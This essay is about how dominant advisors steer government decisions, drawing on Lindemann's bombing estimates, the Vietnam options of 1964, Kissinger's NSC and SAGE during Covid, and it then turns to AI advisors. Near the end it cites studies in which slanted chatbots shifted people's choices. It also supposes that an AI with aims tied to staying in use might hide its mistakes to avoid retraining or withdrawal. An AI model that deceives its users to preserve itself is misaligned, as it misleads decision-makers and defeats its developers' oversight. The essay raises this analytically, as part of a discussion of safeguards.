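Lindemann admitted that in his calculation he had assumed half the bombs would hit built-up areas. He did not mention a report he had initiated the year before, which found that fewer than a third of the bombers attacking a target had come within five miles of it. His claim about morale drew on unpublished research in Hull and Birmingham. The researchers issued their findings nine days later and reported no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health in either town.

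Two scientists challenged Lindemann's estimate. Patrick Blackett, who ran operational research for the navy, thought it was 600% too high. Henry Tizard, another senior adviser, expected 7,000 bombers at most and doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. With those figures, Lindemann's method gives 7 to 14 million people made homeless, about a third of his total. Tizard (1942), in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, also told him that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Lindemann replied that he had made his calculations for the prime minister's benefit and not for statistical analysis.

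The cabinet continued the campaign despite the objections. The air minister, Sinclair (1942), had already called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing" in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42*, though he warned that bomber production depended on several conditions. At the end of May, about a thousand bombers attacked Cologne and destroyed 3,300 buildings. According to the Government of Canada's *Crucible of War, 1939-1945*, life there was more or less back to normal within two weeks, and the attack caused the loss of perhaps one or two months of war production. The official history also records that Britain soon cut its planned force from 4,000 bombers to about 2,500, because the United States wanted American crews to fly American aircraft.

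Historians disagree about how much the memorandum mattered. The air force had received its order to bomb cities six weeks earlier, so Lindemann was defending an existing policy. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, also found that Lindemann's estimate of the tonnage needed differed only slightly from one by the air commander Arthur Tedder. The memorandum probably helped to protect the bombers' share of resources, a smaller effect than its fame suggests.

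The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. Critics accused him of treating Lindemann unfairly, and The Spectator (1962) complained that the argument over personalities had obscured Snow's real question of whether any one scientist should be a government's supreme adviser. *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, in The Harvard Crimson, describes his reply that a country should never again tolerate a "scientific overlord", even the wisest scientist in the world. His argument applies even if Lindemann was honest and competent. Churchill had access to better estimates, but he heard them as objections to the advice of a man he trusted.

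### Three options for Vietnam

On 1 November 1964, guerrillas shelled the American air base at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson had a group of officials under William Bundy, of the State Department, review what the United States could do next. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record the three options they prepared:

- **A:** continue the present policy, with reprisals for major attacks.
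- **B:** bomb North Vietnam hard and fast, without pausing until it gave in.
- **C:** increase the bombing step by step, while remaining open to talks.

The list did not include withdrawal, though an early draft discussed how the United States might limit the damage if South Vietnam fell. The Joint Chiefs' representative objected that the Chiefs saw no acceptable fallback position in Southeast Asia, and the idea was much less prominent in the later papers. In October, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had written a long memorandum in which he questioned the case for bombing and recommended seeking a political settlement. He gave it to Johnson's senior advisors, but Johnson didn't read it until the next year.

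Option C looked moderate largely because of the options presented alongside it. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger joked about officials who offer a president nuclear war, present policy or surrender, with the one they want in the middle. Most of Johnson's senior advisors favoured C or something close to it. On 1 December, Johnson approved a limited first phase, mainly air attacks in Laos, and put off bombing the North. Sustained bombing began in March 1965, and the first American combat battalions landed that month.

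Leslie Gelb, who had directed the work on the Pentagon Papers, and Richard Betts later argued that the advisory system had worked. In their view, Johnson knew he could withdraw but rejected withdrawal because he was determined not to lose South Vietnam. His delay in December also shows that he didn't simply accept the middle option. If Gelb and Betts are right, a fourth option would probably have changed little. But because withdrawal was left off the list, no official had to work out its consequences in as much detail as those of bombing, and Johnson could reject it without seeing a serious estimate of what it would involve.

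### Kissinger's National Security Council

Four years later, Richard Nixon asked Kissinger, his incoming national security assistant, how to organize foreign policy advice. Johnson had made his main decisions at Tuesday lunches with no formal agenda, and officials often left unsure what he had decided. In *Memorandum on a New NSC System*, Kissinger (1968) proposed to make the National Security Council (NSC) the main forum and to give the president "all the realistic alternatives", the costs and benefits of each, and the views of every interested agency. He also warned against surrounding a favoured policy with extreme alternatives as straw men.

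The same pages gave the man who wrote them a great deal of control. As the president's assistant, he would set the council's agenda at the president's direction and after consulting the secretary of state. He would also chair the Review Group, which decided whether a paper deserved the council's attention, included all the relevant alternatives and had accurate facts. His staff would sharpen the options and could study controversial subjects before the departments knew the president was interested.

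Nixon approved the plan within days, and the State Department drafted revisions to it. Kissinger became the dominant figure in foreign policy, and from 1973 he was also secretary of state. The full council met less and less often. Some of the largest decisions bypassed it, including the opening to China, which Kissinger arranged on a secret trip to Beijing in July 1971.

Kissinger's committee chairmanships may not explain all of his influence. By his own account, an assistant's influence comes almost entirely from the president's confidence. The secret diplomacy supports him, since it bypassed the committees. Nixon also distrusted the State Department and wanted control in the White House, which may be why he chose this design. Still, an advisor's promise to list every realistic alternative is worth much less when the advisor also decides what is realistic and which decisions come up for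 discussion.

### Britain's scientists and the missing objective

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises British ministers in a crisis. In early 2020, ministers wanted to know how Covid-19 would spread and what different restrictions would achieve. The Covid-19 Inquiry, in its November 2025 report on how the government made decisions, found that SAGE's advice suffered because ministers had not clearly stated their objectives.

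Suppose one plan slows an epidemic enough for hospitals to cope, but most people eventually catch the disease. Another keeps infections very low, but people live with severe restrictions until a vaccine arrives. A scientist can estimate deaths, hospital admissions and lost school days under both, but the better plan depends on what the government wants. A scientist who has to guess what that is will end up making a political choice.

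SAGE's minutes for 13 March 2020 record its unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would lead to a second peak. That was a reasonable forecast for when restrictions ended. Whether it was a reason not to suppress the virus depended on how ministers planned to use the time gained, for example to expand testing or wait for a vaccine. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

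In October 2021, two House of Commons committees concluded that the slow early approach to Covid-19 had come from official scientific advice, that ministers should have challenged that advice, and that groupthink had affected both scientists and ministers. Outsiders could not easily object, because SAGE's advice was not public until 29 May 2020.

In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) acknowledges the finding that its predecessors failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy. It says that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will now be invited to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency, and that officials will improve the register of experts and try to publish advice sooner. These changes may bring in better advice and more criticism, but scientists won't learn from them what ministers are trying to achieve. To make that clear,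 a minister has to ask a question like "Which of these measures would keep intensive care units below capacity until June, and how many school days would pupils miss under each one?"

### Making advisors argue

The best-known remedy for a dominant advisor is multiple advocacy, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972. George wanted presidents to hear strong advocates for competing policies before they decided. He set three conditions:

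- No advocate has a large advantage in power, information, staff or skill at argument.
- The president, or someone acting for the president, supervises the debate.
- There is enough time for a real exchange.

A neutral manager would look after the process, finding an advocate for any unpopular option that had none and supplying analysts to any side that lacked them. George thought this person should not also recommend policies or speak for the administration, since an advocate can't manage the process fairly, but Kissinger did all three jobs.

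The proposal would have helped in 1942, when a neutral manager could have made Lindemann and Tizard agree on a single table of assumptions, and in 1964, when one could have had Ball's group assess the consequences of withdrawal as carefully as Bundy's group assessed those of bombing. In a reply to George, I. M. Destler pointed to the idea's limits and drawbacks. A president who has little time or dislikes open conflict may not want such a debate, and nobody can make him listen to it.

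John Burke and Fred Greenstein compared Dwight Eisenhower's decision not to fight in Vietnam in 1954 with Lyndon Johnson's decision to fight there in 1965. Eisenhower's advisors debated one another in well-prepared meetings, while Johnson's often failed to confront their disagreements directly. But the two presidents also differed in military experience and faced different political pressures, so the comparison is suggestive but can't show how much the debates mattered.

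Experiments allow better comparisons, though on smaller problems. In 1986, David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups that had to argue against a proposal made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to accept the result. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagreed improved a group's thinking more than someone playing devil's advocate. Telling another copy of the same AI to object may therefore give a weaker second opinion than consulting an advisor that really disagrees.

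Adding advocates doesn't help much if they all lean the same way. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let a panel of outside experts called Team B challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet strength. Its members were mostly chosen for their hawkish views, and the panel overestimated several Soviet weapons programmes. No equally strong panel argued the other side, so the exercise replaced one possible bias with another.

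### When the biased advisor is an AI

Researchers have begun to test whether slanted AI advice changes policy choices. In experiments published in 2025, Jillian Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans. In one task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final one. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative slant without telling the participants.

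The final budgets moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when it went against the participant's own party. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The experiment shows that a short conversation can shift a spending decision, but the mayors were imaginary, and nobody had to defend a budget to voters or a finance department. A real mayor with staff and a public record to protect might be swayed less.

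An AI can have a similar effect without giving any advice. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Their texts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a later survey. So an official who uses an AI only to draft options for a minister could pick up its slant and pass it on as their own.

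### What changes when the advisor is an AI

The methods that human advisors used to steer decisions would also work for an AI. A minister reads "400 people will die" the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and is no more likely to consider an option missing from a list because an AI left it out. It is less certain that the protections people had against human advisors would also work against an AI.

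Human advisors had rivals of equal ability. Tizard and Blackett took only weeks to find the weak points in Lindemann's calculation because they understood bombing statistics as well as he did. If an AI becomes far more capable than any human expert, only another AI may be able to find the weak points in its advice. Scoring such AIs against each other could give them a reason to expose mistakes, but they may share the same bias.

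Human advisors also had careers to lose. An official who planned to mislead a minister had to consider colleagues who might talk, archives that would eventually open, and their own future career. This safeguard was imperfect, since Lindemann kept Churchill's trust and returned to his cabinet in 1951. An AI has no comparable career. Its developers can retrain or withdraw it, but if it has aims of its own that depend on staying in use, that threat could encourage it to hide its mistakes as easily as to avoid them.

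Lindemann advised one prime minister, but a single AI model could advise hundreds of governments and cities at once. A slight preference for one kind of policy would then appear in its advice to all of them, so a city wouldn't discover it by comparing the advice it received with a neighbouring city's.

Someone asking an AI has one advantage over Churchill, who could not have asked for a fresh estimate from a version of Lindemann who had never recommended bombing. The asker can start a new conversation and reword the question, describe the outcomes as deaths instead of survivors, or add an extreme option. If the extra option makes the advisor switch between the two original ones, the asker has learned with little effort that the advice depends on which options are listed.

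### "What should we be asking you?"

A government that doesn't understand a subject may be tempted to ask the advisor which questions to ask. Doing so gives the advisor control of the agenda. Even if its list of questions doesn't recommend any policy, the advisor can decide what the government will think about next.

The tram council ran this risk when its advisor proposed ten questions and left out the landfill. Similarly, a health ministry with time to investigate only ten questions about pandemics could spend six months on its advisor's sensible questions about vaccines and never consider ventilation in schools and hospitals, even if that would save more lives.

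Letting the advisor add questions but never remove any is a good rule when there is plenty of time, but it can fail when time is short. If the ministry has eight questions of its own and the advisor adds twelve that look more urgent, the staff will drop some of theirs to make room. The ministry should therefore reserve places in advance, perhaps seven for its own questions and three for outside suggestions, and take those three from more than one source.

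The obvious objection is that a superhumanly capable advisor may be most valuable for noticing what everyone else has missed. A ministry that refuses all its suggestions will ask only about dangers it already knows. In 1942, the government badly needed somebody to ask what share of the bombs would hit their targets, and the answer mattered more than any argument about morale.

The ministry can get some of this benefit from a narrower request. After writing down its own options and estimates, it can ask the advisor, "Which of these figures, if wrong, would most change our ranking of the options?" The staff can check the reply by changing the figure and recalculating the ranking. In Lindemann's calculation, reducing the share of bombs on target from a half to a quarter halves the estimated number of people made homeless, which anyone can confirm in a minute. The advisor could still keep quiet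 about an option the ministry has left out, so the ministry should also ask critics of its plans what they would add.

The ministry should write down its objectives before it reads any suggestions. Otherwise, it may read a list of ten questions about hospital beds and conclude that it cares most about hospital beds.
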